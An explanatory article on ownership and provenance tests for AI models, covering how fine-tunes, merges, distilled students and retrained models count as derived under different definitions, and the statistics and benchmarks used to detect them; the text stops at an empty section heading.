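# Which Related Models an Ownership Test Should Detect: Copies, Merges, Distilled Students and Reimplementations

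## What does it mean for one model to be derived from another?

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers and a plan for combining them. Producing the numbers can cost millions of dollars, but copying or slightly altering them costs almost nothing, so people argue about where a given model came from. A company may suspect that a competitor's new model is its own under another name. A firm that discovers a security flaw in one model may need to find every other model in its products that descends from it. An ownership test compares a source model, whose owner makes the claim, with a suspect model to determine whether the suspect is derived from the source.

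Nearly everyone agrees that a copy with some extra training is derived from the original, and that a new model built to a published design is not. Researchers, licences and courts differ on whether to count models blended from several parents and models trained on another model's answers. The scope of a test, licence or claim is the set of relationships it counts as derivation. Two tests with different scopes can give opposite results for the same pair of models without either being wrong.

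### How developers make and rework models

A model consists of an architecture and a set of numbers called weights. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, how wide they are, and the order of its operations. Before training, a developer sets the weights to random numbers, called the random initialisation. Training then adjusts them step by step until the model predicts its training data well. If two developers use the same architecture and data but different random initialisations, their finished models will probably behave much alike, but their weights will have almost nothing in common when compared number by number.

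Many developers skip this because they start with someone else's finished weights. Fine-tuning trains those weights further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Pruning shrinks a model by removing weights, units or whole layers. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, usually by weighted averaging, and needs no training.

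In distillation, by contrast, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, which doesn't require copying the teacher's weights. The student's weights may start from random numbers or from a finished model the developer already has. People call both distillation, which causes a good deal of the confusion in this subject.

How someone can copy a model depends on their access to it. Some developers publish their models' weights, while others offer only an application programming interface (API), through which customers send text and receive answers. Those answers are enough for distillation, but pruning or merging requires the weights. Access also limits the person running an ownership test, who may have the suspect model's weights or only its answers.

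### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

An ownership test reduces its evidence to a score that measures how closely the suspect model resembles the source, and labels the suspect "derived" if the score reaches a threshold. The test makes a false accusation when a model with none of the relationships in scope reaches the threshold, and it misses a real derivative that scores below it. According to *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025), a false accusation may lead a company to start a lawsuit or retrain a model that had nothing wrong with it, while a miss leaves a flawed or unlicensed model in use.

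Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but lets more derivatives through. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe three ways for a judge to choose it. The judge can train several independent models, meaning models with none of the relationships in scope, and use their highest score. This threshold is low enough that few stolen models will escape detection, but an independent model outside the sample may well exceed it. The judge can instead extract several models from the source and use their lowest score, which makes false accusations less likely but lets a thief escape detection by altering the copy a little more. Averaging the scores of both groups gives a threshold in between, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible choice for realistic use. All three methods require models already sorted into derived and independent,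 so the threshold depends on which relationships the judge counts as derivation.

Many tests also state a null hypothesis, which is an innocent explanation for the evidence. They then report a p-value, the probability of a score at least this extreme if that explanation were true. A p-value of 0.001 means that about one innocent pair in a thousand would look this alike, not that there is a 99.9 per cent probability that the suspect is derived. Even a tiny p-value is evidence only against the stated null hypothesis. Nikolić and colleagues compare the suspect's answers with those of the source and those of control models known to be unrelated to it. Their null hypothesis is roughly that the suspect is no closer to the source than to the controls. Rejecting it shows that the suspect is unusually close to the source, but they concede that two models trained on similar data can be close without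 either being derived from the other.

How pairs of models are labelled affects a test's measured error rates, even when its scores stay the same. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested an answer-based method on 770 pairs, 98 labelled as related and 672 as unrelated. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of unrelated pairs test positive, the method found 87.8 per cent of the related ones. That is about 86 related pairs found, 12 missed, and six or seven unrelated pairs wrongly flagged. Moving a few dozen pairs from one label to the other would change these error rates.

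### Weights, outputs, training data and design

Four things can pass from a source model to a suspect: weights, outputs, training data and design. Copies, fine-tunes and quantised versions start from all of the source's weights, while pruned models, merges and models that borrow a few layers use only some of them. In distillation, the suspect is trained on the source's outputs. Training data pass when a second developer obtains the dataset through a leak or a purchase, or because it was already public. Design includes the architecture and the training recipe, which developers often publish.

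A developer who copies a model's weights also gets its architecture and whatever the weights absorbed from the training data. A teacher model's outputs also carry some of the influence of its training data, because the teacher learned its answers from that data. But a developer can use the same architecture and training data without taking any weights or outputs from the source model.

Published definitions of derivation differ mainly in which of the four they count, and almost none counts design alone. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) states the common position. It puts models fine-tuned, pruned or quantised from the source in the positive class and independently trained models in the negative class, even if the latter share public data with the source or resemble it in architecture, size or benchmark results.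 Definitions disagree about whether to count outputs, private data and weights that are passed on only in part.

### Where researchers draw the line

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, count two models as related only if their weights trace back to the same random initialisation. The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights, θ₁ and θ₂, are statistically independent, with only the initial weights treated as random. Everything else, including the choice and order of training data, belongs to a learning algorithm *A*, a fixed function that turns starting weights into final ones. A fine-tuned suspect has θ₂ = *A*(θ₁), so it depends on the source by construction. A model pruned or spliced from parts of the source depends on it too. Sibling models, which are derived from the same ancestor but not from each other, also count as dependent because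 statistical dependence has no direction. Two models that started from separately drawn random weights are independent, even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

Treating a distilled student as independent of its teacher is a convention, though a coherent one. Taken literally, a student does depend on its teacher, since a different teacher would have given different answers. But the student cannot learn the order of the teacher's hidden units from those answers, because reordering the units, along with their connections, does not change the answers. The exact version of the test checks for a shared order, so it cannot help an owner whose complaint is about distillation. This narrow scope lets Zhu and colleagues compute p-values that are valid whatever data either model trained on. Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the architecture of Meta's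 Llama 2, the test identified all 69 dependent pairs.

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for recognising copied language models, defines a suspect as derived if it "inherits a substantial portion of its learned parameters" from the source, and with them its behaviour. Similar behaviour that arose some other way does not qualify. The definition agrees with that of Zhu and colleagues on most clear cases, and it has the advantage of matching what people usually mean by a copy. But it gives no figure for "substantial". If fine-tuning shifts every weight by only a tiny amount, the new model has presumably still inherited all of them. A merge in which the source contributes a tenth of each weight is much harder to classify.

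Nikolić and colleagues use effort as the criterion. They ask whether someone obtained the suspect by "lighter customization" of the source, which typically needs orders of magnitude less computation than training from scratch. In their example, a startup downloads a company's model, fine-tunes it, and announces that it trained the result itself. Besides fine-tuning, they mention prompt engineering, which leaves the weights unchanged, and mixture-of-experts constructions, which can reuse parts of an old model in a new architecture. The criterion fits the company's complaint well, because the startup avoided the expense of training a model from scratch.

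The cost criterion does not set a clear boundary, however. Llemma, a mathematics model fine-tuned from Llama 2, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments), which Zhu and colleagues put at 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's own training budget. That is less than training from scratch would take, but not orders of magnitude less. Llemma clearly depends on Llama 2 under the initialisation criterion, but it is a doubtful case under a strict reading of the cost criterion, and more training would make it more doubtful. Nikolić and colleagues also extend the problem to any derivation that might violate licensing terms, so the definition depends partly on how each licence is written.

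Older work on model extraction counts a model as derived if it copies the source's function or knowledge, whether or not any weights were copied. This work began with image classifiers that companies offered through APIs, where the obvious way to steal a model was to send it many images, record the labels it returned, and train a new model on them. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, divide suspect models into surrogates, which are stolen, and reference models, which are benign. Surrogates include modified copies of the source and models trained from scratch on labels it supplied, while reference models are trained on the true labels. The two groups differ in their mistakes, because a surrogate is meant to agree with the source even where the source is wrong.

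Lukas and colleagues build their test directly on this division. They look for slightly altered images that draw a particular wrong answer from the source and from surrogates, but not from reference models, and they rate each image by the formula

conferrability = (share of surrogates giving the wrong answer) × (1 − share of reference models giving it).

The owner trains 18 surrogates and 18 reference models and keeps only images that score at least 0.95. A single exception among the 36 models lowers the score to 17/18, or about 0.944, so an image is kept only if it fools every surrogate and no reference model. The kept images form a fingerprint, a distinctive feature that the source already has and its derivatives should share. If the owner had sorted the 36 models differently, the search would have found different images.

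In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) treat the owner's private training set, rather than the model itself, as the stolen property. They argue that every stolen model contains direct or indirect information from that set, however the thief got the model. A model tends to be more confident about examples it trained on than about similar new ones, and even a student that never saw those examples inherits some of the extra confidence. By comparing a suspect's confidence on the two groups, an owner could claim theft with more than 99 per cent confidence while revealing only 50 training examples. The routes to theft they list include querying an API, fine-tuning a leaked copy, distilling the source, and obtaining the dataset and training a new model on it from scratch.

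Researchers who study model extraction disagree about whether a model trained on the owner's data with true labels counts as stolen. Lukas and colleagues train their reference models this way and treat them as innocent. Maini and colleagues consider such a model stolen if the data were private, so a fingerprint made by Lukas and colleagues' method is designed not to flag a model that Maini and colleagues' method is meant to detect. Lukas and colleagues reason that an attacker with plenty of correctly labelled data could train a model honestly and would have no need to steal one. This assumes that the attacker obtained the data honestly, so it fails if the data were what the attacker wanted to steal.

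Recent work on language models has mostly returned to defining derivation by weights. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, define a derived model as the result of a transformation of the source, "such as fine-tuning, quantization, or model merging". Their list omits distillation, as does the positive class of Wu and colleagues. Yet one of the six models they treat as a protected source is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on outputs of its much larger R1. This source model is itself derived from Llama by weights and, if training on outputs counts, from R1 as well.

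### How benchmark labels settle the question

In practice, the people who label a benchmark determine which models count as derived, more than the definition at the start of a paper does. A benchmark is a collection of models labeled with the correct answers, and researchers measure a test's error rates against those labels.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, define derivation much as Nikolić and colleagues do, and give fine-tuning, quantisation and changes of architecture as examples of light customisation. They collected 455 language models for their benchmark from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Their ground truth was a field in each model's description where the uploader can declare which base model it was fine-tuned from. They write that this field covers full fine-tuning, knowledge distillation and training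 on human feedback. They excluded models with no explicit derivation link.

The field covers distillation only in a limited sense. It is meant to name the model that was fine-tuned, so for a distilled student it will normally name the model that supplied the starting weights. The teacher need not appear anywhere. If the teacher were among the candidates but not the declared base, it would be labelled unrelated, and detecting its influence would count as a false positive. For example, the benchmark's list of most prolific ancestors is headed "pre-trained" models, but the second entry, with 21 derived models, is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose name identifies it as a distilled student.

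Shao and colleagues define a derived model as one that inherits weights, but their benchmark, LeaFBench, labels both merged and distilled models as derivatives. It contains 149 model instances built on seven base models. Two of the methods they tested compare weights directly, and both reached an AUC of 1.000 on the distilled models. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model.) Such methods could not detect a student that started from random weights, so these distilled models probably began as copies of the base and then trained on another model's outputs. If so, the labels fit the definition, but a perfect score on these models is not evidence that a method can detect students that started from random weights.

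*Stemma* counts any two models in the same group as related. Zhang and colleagues assembled seven groups of eight models. Each group contains a pre-trained model, an instruction-tuned version and six further variants made by fine-tuning, merging, quantisation or distillation. Each of the 14 source models therefore has seven related partners, which gives 98 related pairs. When the instruction-tuned version is the source, its partners include its own parent and its siblings. The definition used by Qiu and colleagues would exclude siblings, because neither model was obtained from the other. They mention models of the same family as distractors that can mislead their method. Flagging siblings is therefore correct on one 2026 benchmark and an error on another.

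Labels can also be dominated by one kind of derivation, or be too easy to guess. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined HuggingBench, in which one task is to name the base of a derived model. Of the 2,055 test cases, 94 per cent are fine-tunes, so a good score reflects almost entirely performance on fine-tunes. The benchmark omits the structured part of each model's description, where the base may be declared, but the remaining text often names the base anyway. A simple program that picked the first model mentioned in the text was right in 54.2 per cent of cases, while the benchmark's strongest published method, which uses the network of links between models, ranked the right base first in 44.2 per cent when rerun for the audit.

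### Eight suspects under four definitions

The table below applies the four published criteria to eight suspects. The shared-initialisation column follows Zhu and colleagues, the inherited-weights column follows Shao and colleagues, the cheap-customisation column follows Nikolić and colleagues, and the last column represents the extraction literature. The verdicts are based on what each definition implies, whether or not any existing test could detect the relationship. Several are interpretations, because the definition was not written with that suspect in mind.

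For the two students, the source is the teacher, and the third party's base is unrelated to it. A student built on such a base is derived from the base under all the weight-based definitions, so the base's owner can have a stronger claim than the teacher's owner. The cost criterion is hard to apply here because the work cost little, but the developer customised the third party's model rather than the source. For the merge, the source contributes 10 per cent of each weight and an unrelated model contributes the rest. Statistical dependence has no minimum, so even 1 per cent would count under the initialisation criterion. The retrained model starts from new random numbers and learns from the original data, never from the source's answers.

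| Suspect | Shared random initialisation | Substantial inherited weights | Cheap customisation | Copied function or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Derived | Derived | Derived | Derived |
| Fine-tune | Derived | Derived | Derived, unless the extra training was very long | Derived |
| Pruned model | Derived | Derived, if enough remains | Derived | Derived |
| Merge with a 10% share | Derived, at any share | Unclear: no figure for "substantial" | Derived: merging needs no training | Depends on what function or knowledge survives |
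| Student with fresh weights | Independent | Independent | Probably independent: the student trains from scratch | Derived |
| Student built on a third party's base | Independent of the teacher | Independent of the teacher | Unclear: cheap, but a customisation of the base | Derived |
| Same architecture retrained on the same data | Independent | Independent | Independent | Disputed: benign for Lukas, stolen for Maini if the data were private |
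| Unrelated model | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent |

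## Is a heavily fine-tuned copy still derived from the original?

Llemma was fine-tuned from Llama 2 on 750 billion more tokens, and some independent models' next-token predictions are now closer to Llama 2's than Llemma's are. Anyone with both sets of weights can still show that the two models share an origin, because the similarity between the weights is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Whether Llemma counts as derived depends on whether "derived" refers to where its weights came from or to how much of the original is left in them.

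### A p-value from shuffled copies

Zhu and colleagues' permutation test relies on the fact that reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change its outputs. Each block of a language model contains a small network with thousands of these units. Random initialisation makes every order of the units equally likely, and ordinary training applies the same rule to each unit. If the starting weights had been in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. A shuffled copy of the finished model is therefore as probable as the model itself. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable, and a tester can make as many as needed without retraining.

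The test has four steps:

1. Compare the source and the suspect weight by weight and record their similarity.
2. Shuffle the source's hidden units at random and record how similar the shuffled copy is to the suspect.
3. Repeat the second step until there are T shuffled copies.
4. Count the copies that resemble the suspect more than the real source does, settling ties at random. If there are K of them, the p-value is (K + 1)/(T + 1).

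If the two models are independent, the suspect is no more likely to resemble the source with its units in their real order than in any other order, so the real similarity score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of T + 1 scores. If the suspect is a fine-tune, its 500th unit, for example, began as the source's 500th unit and usually still resembles it. Shuffling the source's units breaks up these pairs, so the suspect is more similar to the real source than to any of the shuffled copies.

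Even when the original ranks first against T shuffled copies of itself, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(T + 1), because an independent model would rank first that often by luck. Zhu and colleagues used 99 copies, so their smallest possible p-value was 0.01. An owner who screened 1,000 independent models at that level would expect to wrongly accuse about ten of them. A p-value of one in a million would require 999,999 shuffled copies, each compared with the suspect across billions of weights.

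A second version of the test removes this limit by matching units. The tester takes one block and computes the cosine similarity (how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction) between every unit in the source and every unit in the suspect. The tester then pairs the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. In a fine-tune, most units pair with their own counterparts. In an independent model, the pairing is a random shuffle. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order:

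r = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of hidden units and dᵢ is the difference between the two positions in the i-th pair. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, all the differences are 0 and r is 1. For random pairings, r follows a known distribution centered on 0, so the tester can calculate the p-value directly instead of making shuffled copies. The tester calculates a p-value for each block and combines them with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent p-values.

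These p-values depend on two assumptions about the source's training. The initialisation must make every order of the units equally likely, which standard schemes do. The training algorithm must also not depend on the units' positions, so that shuffling the units before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterwards. The usual algorithms meet this condition, but one that set each unit's learning rate by its position would not. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, violates the strict form of the condition. Zhu and colleagues extend their proof to cover dropout and note that developers of language models now rarely use it.

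The proof needs no assumptions about how the developer trained the suspect model, so an owner can rely on the p-value without trusting that developer. But the test compares only models with the same architecture. A thief can also defeat it by shuffling the units of a stolen copy, which takes almost no effort and leaves the copy's answers unchanged. Shuffling makes the test miss the copy but does not cause a false accusation.

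### Results on Llama 2 and its relatives

Zhu and colleagues ran both versions on all 210 pairs of their 21 Llama-architecture models. With shuffled copies, Llama 2 scored the minimum of 0.01 against four of its descendants, including Llemma and the chat model Vicuna 1.5, and between 0.26 and 0.98 against four independent models. With matching, all 69 dependent pairs scored below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can handle, so Llemma's extensive extra training made no measurable difference.

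Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, also had a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ against Llama 2 70B. Two other models of the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.571 and 0.539, as expected for independent models.

Comparing the models' outputs worked much less well. Zhu and colleagues measured how far each model's next-token probabilities diverged from Llama 2's. Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained further on computer code, diverged more than the first Llama and Amber, two models that are independent of Llama 2.

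Zhu and colleagues designed another test for a second, unconstrained setting, to deal with thieves who shuffle a model's hidden units. Each hidden unit in a Llama-style model has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, and the model multiplies their results together. A thief who reorders the units' gate weights must apparently reorder their up weights in the same way, or the model's answers will change. The test matches units between the two models once by their gate values and once by their up values, then checks whether the two pairings agree. In a derived copy they should agree whatever order the thief chose.

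This test comes with no proof, because nobody can list every way to disguise a copy. Zhu and colleagues instead checked its scores on the 141 independent pairs and found them spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. All the dependent pairs scored 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less. In a harder trial, they took Vicuna 1.5 and replaced the small network in one block at a time with a wider one, trained from scratch to imitate the original. The test still detected the replaced block in all 32 trials, with no score above about 10⁻²⁶. The evidence against false accusations is weaker than these scores might imply. 141 independent pairs are enough to check that a score below 0.05 is about as rare as it should be, but not to measure how often an independent pair would score one in a million.

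### Testing from answers alone

An owner who can only query the suspect model cannot match its units to the original's. Nikolić and colleagues developed a tester for this situation. It gives several models the same short random prompts and records the first token each one returns. It avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would complete the same way. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which their first tokens match.

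No fixed rate of agreement proves derivation, so the tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with each control model. A z-test, a standard comparison of two percentages, gives a p-value for the source's lead over each control, and the source must have a significant lead over all of them. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a fluke, so the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the overall risk of a false lead at 5 per cent. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

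Suppose a suspect agrees with the source on 62 per cent of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 48 per cent. If the true rates were equal, the best estimate of both would be 55 per cent. The standard error of the difference would then be √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000), or about 0.022. The difference of 0.14 is 6.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The other nine controls agree with the suspect less often, so their p-values are smaller and the test is positive.

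Suppose the source agreed on only 50 per cent of the prompts. Its lead of two percentage points over the control would be less than one standard error, with a p-value of about 0.19, and the result would be negative. With 10,000 prompts, the same lead would give a p-value of about 0.002 and a positive result. The extra prompts give stronger evidence that the lead is real, but not that it comes from shared weights.

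Nikolić and colleagues saw this effect when they ran the tester on two collections containing over 600 models in total, one of models with 1 to 4 billion weights and the other of smaller models. Going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall, the share of real derivatives found, from 81 to 89 per cent on the larger models and from 56 to 77 per cent on the smaller ones. Precision, the share of positive results that are correct, fell from 100 to 98 per cent on the larger models and from 95 to 92 per cent on the smaller ones. With 3,000 prompts, they report precision of 90 to 95 per cent and recall of 80 to 90 per cent.

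When the tester had to pick the right parent from a list of candidates, precision was 90 per cent, meaning that one positive result in ten was wrong. That error rate would be alarming in a lawsuit, but an ordinary accusation is closer to checking one named candidate. When the tester did that, precision was close to 100 per cent and recall was about the same.

More prompts cannot fix every miss, because some suspect models resemble another model more than their own parent. The true parent was the most similar model in 93 per cent of cases in one collection and 89 per cent in the other. Nikolić and colleagues expect such misses after heavy fine-tuning on large and varied data, which they consider uncommon because it costs nearly as much as training from scratch. A poor choice of control models can also cause both false positives and false negatives.

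### Where detection weakens

LeaFBench, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues, shows which modifications make a derived model hardest to detect. It uses eight methods to compare 13 source models with 149 suspects. The table gives the AUC for four of these methods; an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. HuRef combines weight matrices into quantities that shuffling does not change, and PDF compares the spread of the attention weights from layer to layer. REEF compares the models' internal activity on the same inputs. TRAP uses only the models' answers. It searches for a prompt that makes the source give a preset reply, then checks whether the suspect gives the same reply.

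| Modification | HuRef (weights) | PDF (weights) | REEF (activity) | TRAP (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.757 |
| General fine-tuning | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.843 | 0.619 |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.661 |
| Quantisation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.851 | 0.743 |
| Merging | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.670 |
| Distillation onto the source's weights | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.843 | 0.567 |

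The last column shows TRAP, which had the highest AUC of the four answer-based methods on every row. General fine-tuning was the hardest modification for both weight-based methods, but they still rarely failed. All their errors involved TinyLlama, and they separated derivatives from unrelated models perfectly for the other 12 source models. The distilled suspects in the last row inherited their source's weights, so DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, counts as a derivative of Qwen2.5-14B.

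The gap is wider at the strict thresholds needed to support an accusation. With false positives held to 1 per cent, PDF found 99.2 per cent of derivatives and HuRef 94.3 per cent, while the best answer-based method found 35.6 per cent. Answer-based methods did especially badly when the source was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. TRAP's AUC was 0.504 for the base version of Qwen2.5-14B and 0.889 for the instruction-tuned version. Shao and colleagues suggest that base models give more random and varied answers, so there is less of a pattern to recognise.

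More recent work has narrowed this gap for some models. Yang and colleagues have the suspect model write long answers, then calculate how probable each token is under the source and under several reference models. With the false positive rate held to 3 per cent, their method detected every tested derivative of Qwen2.5-7B and 92.6 per cent of those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but only 54.2 per cent of those of Llama 3.1 8B. Quantised copies stayed close to their source, while fine-tuned and merged models moved further from it.

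One plausible reason that weights keep traces of the original model much longer than answers do is that fine-tuning changes some parts of the weights more than others. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research that broke weight matrices down into directions of different strength. Fine-tuning mostly changed the weak directions, while the strong ones, which carry the model's general knowledge, stayed much the same. A small change in the weak directions can still alter which word comes next.

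### Shared history and present resemblance

Under a historical definition, a suspect model is derived if its training began from the source's weights, however much it is trained afterwards. Under the other definition, it is derived only while enough of the source remains in it. A lightly tuned copy is derived under both definitions, but a model retrained until little of the original is left is derived only under the first.

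The second reading needs a way to measure how much of the original is left, and the available measures give very different results. Wang and colleagues applied six of them to Llama 2 and its descendants. Vicuna 1.5 scored at least 0.976 out of 1 on all six. Llemma scored 0.51 when they compared weights directly, 0.95 on one of their own measures, and 0.998 on REEF. A copy of Llama 2 with reordered weights behaves exactly like the original, but it scored only 0.39 on the direct comparison, lower than Llemma.

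Models fine-tuned from the same base can also resemble each other less than models trained independently do. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the words that models are close to producing when they answer 250 factual questions. Models trained independently on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, against 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base. Correcting for differences in vocabulary narrowed the gap to 0.35 against 0.33. A threshold low enough to flag the typical fine-tune on this measure would also flag many independent models trained on the same text.

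*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) separates the effect of descent from that of training data by training a base model further on either children's stories or computer code, then giving the same extra training to a model with a different random initialisation. Several existing measures mostly tracked how similar the training text was, not descent. A fingerprint based on traces of the random initialisation did track descent. It also persisted in descendants of Llama 2 whose further training ranged from 5 million to 500 billion tokens.

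Two models can also share a history and show almost no resemblance. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the distance between models as an angle, from 0 for equivalent weights to about 1.57, a right angle, for unrelated ones. It compares two training runs of Pythia-410M, a small research model, that began with the same random weights and used nearly the same text. The distance between them was 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end, after 143,000. The finished models are dependent under the shared-initialisation criterion, although by this measure they are almost as far apart as unrelated models.

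The Pythia runs also show a weakness in the historical reading. At the start they shared only random initial weights, which took no effort to produce and contained no knowledge, so a developer who copied them would have gained nothing. If derivation is meant to capture what an owner has lost, it should require that the suspect model started from *trained* weights, not just from the same random initialisation.

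A test can also find no resemblance even though traces of the original remain. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training the smaller model at length on outputs from larger ones. Ritch measured a distance of 1.565 between the two, which would suggest that they are independent, but Zhu and colleagues matched blocks of the small model to their source blocks in the large one.

Token counts are a poor guide to how heavily someone has fine-tuned a model. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the Pythia runs, the squared distance between an earlier version and the finished model grew almost linearly with the sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps. A long run of small steps can therefore change a model less than a short run of large ones. Even rounding the weights can change a model more than fine-tuning does. Storing the weights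 in 3 bits moved a model by 0.53, while 100 steps of fine-tuning moved it by 0.018.

The historical reading is easier to defend in a dispute about copying, provided it covers only trained weights. It gives a yes-or-no answer, and in Llemma's case that answer could still be proved after further training equal to more than a third of the original training. It is less useful to a security team looking for models that share a flaw, because a descendant may have lost the flaw.

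### Siblings and the direction of copying

Suppose two startups each fine-tune Llama 2 with Meta's permission and later accuse each other of theft, though neither has taken anything from the other. Both run the matching test and get a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The result rules out independence, but only because both models started from Llama 2's weights.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot tell a fine-tune from a sibling. Six of the 21 models in their results were trained from scratch and the other 15 are fine-tunes, so only 15 of the 69 dependent pairs join a fine-tune to the base model it ultimately came from. Most of the other 54 pairs are probably siblings or more distant relatives.

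An owner whose own model is a fine-tune therefore has to prove the narrower claim that the suspect model contains the owner's changes to the base. In principle, the owner could subtract the public base's weights from both models and compare what remains. A model derived from the owner's should contain those changes, while one fine-tuned separately from the same base should have mostly different ones. The comparison would be less clear if both developers had fine-tuned on the same data.

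When one model is derived from another, a similarity score does not show which came first, because the score is the same in either direction. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that the tester by Nikolić and colleagues has the same limitation. That tester can name a parent only because its user supplies a list of candidates. Ogawa and colleagues argue that anyone deciding who holds the rights must also establish the order in which the models were created.

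Ogawa and colleagues use what fine-tuning adds to a model to tell parent from child. If a developer fine-tunes a model on translation, the new model will assign higher probabilities to the translations it trained on, and its own descendants will tend to inherit the increase. The average log-probability of those examples therefore rises from parent to child, and swapping the two models reverses the sign of the change. The method scores every possible parent-child pair this way and chooses the family tree with the highest total score. On 25 small trees, with the actual training examples available, it identified the right parent for 74 per cent of models. Guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time in a tree of seven models.

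These were favourable conditions. The method needs a complete set of the models in the family and a list of every fine-tuning task used, and it does not handle merged models. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) instead works out from the weights which model came from which, but its user must already know whether each model's training made it more general or more specialised. A developer accused of copying is unlikely to volunteer any of this information. In most disputes, investigators will have to establish the direction from release dates, training logs and saved intermediate versions of the models.

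## Does a merged model, or one with a borrowed part, count?

Unlike a fine-tuned model, a merged model has several parents, and the owner of each can truthfully say that the merged model came from theirs. A developer can also copy a few layers from one model and train the rest from scratch. In both cases the suspect model may contain only part of the source, so a definition of derivation has to specify how much of the source is enough.

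### The arithmetic of a merge

Let θ₀ stand for the weights of a base model. One developer fine-tunes the base and changes its weights by t₁. Another developer separately fine-tunes it and changes them by t₂. Someone else then merges the two fine-tunes, giving the first a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 0.9:

0.1(θ₀ + t₁) + 0.9(θ₀ + t₂) = θ₀ + 0.1t₁ + 0.9t₂

Both fine-tunes contain the base, so a merge that takes a tenth of one and nine tenths of the other still contains all of it. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the base, 0.520 in the first fine-tune and 0.490 in the second. In the merged model it is 0.493, which is the base's 0.500 plus a tenth of the first change and nine tenths of the second.

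Three owners could claim this model. The base owner's claim is as strong as it would be against an ordinary fine-tune. The second fine-tuner's claim is based on nine tenths of t₂, and the first's on only a tenth of t₁. All three claims can hold at once, so a positive test for one owner doesn't show that the model came from that owner alone.

Similarity scores don't show these differences. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares a merge of three Mistral 7B fine-tunes with each of its parents. The weights had cosine similarities of 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989, mostly because all four models share the same base. A fine-tune of Mistral 7B that played no part in the merge would probably score almost as high. *FNF* (2026) traced EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge of the same three models, to its parents by comparing patterns of internal activity, but such a match doesn't show the proportions either. A high similarity score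 only identifies a model's family, and *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats working out the relationships inside the family as a separate stage.

The same arithmetic applies to claims that a test survives merging. Wu and colleagues blended Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the source in their experiment, with Qwen3-1.7B in varying proportions, and the AUC of their fingerprint stayed at 1.0 throughout. Because Qwen3-1.7B is a fine-tune of that source, every blend contained the whole source plus some fraction of the fine-tuning. The result is therefore good evidence that the fingerprint survives fine-tuning but weak evidence that it survives dilution.

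Many merges are more complicated than a weighted average, so a single figure for a parent's share describes them poorly. Task arithmetic adds the changes to the base with any multipliers the developer chooses, so the result can be θ₀ + t₁ + t₂, with both changes present in full. TIES keeps only the largest changes from each fine-tune (the top 20 per cent, for example), uses a weighted vote to choose a sign where they differ, and averages the changes with that sign. DARE deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes a method that chooses a separate ratio for each weight matrix. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) merges a vision-language model with a robot-control model using learned ratios, and the result is closer to the robot model in every layer.

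Some "merges" combine no weights. *AttnDiff* also covers FuseLLM-7B, which combines the predictions of three models: Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Its weights had a similarity of 0.9997 to Llama 2's, 0.02 to OpenLLaMA's and zero to MPT's. Under a definition based on inherited weights, only the owner of Llama 2 has a claim.

### Recovering the proportions

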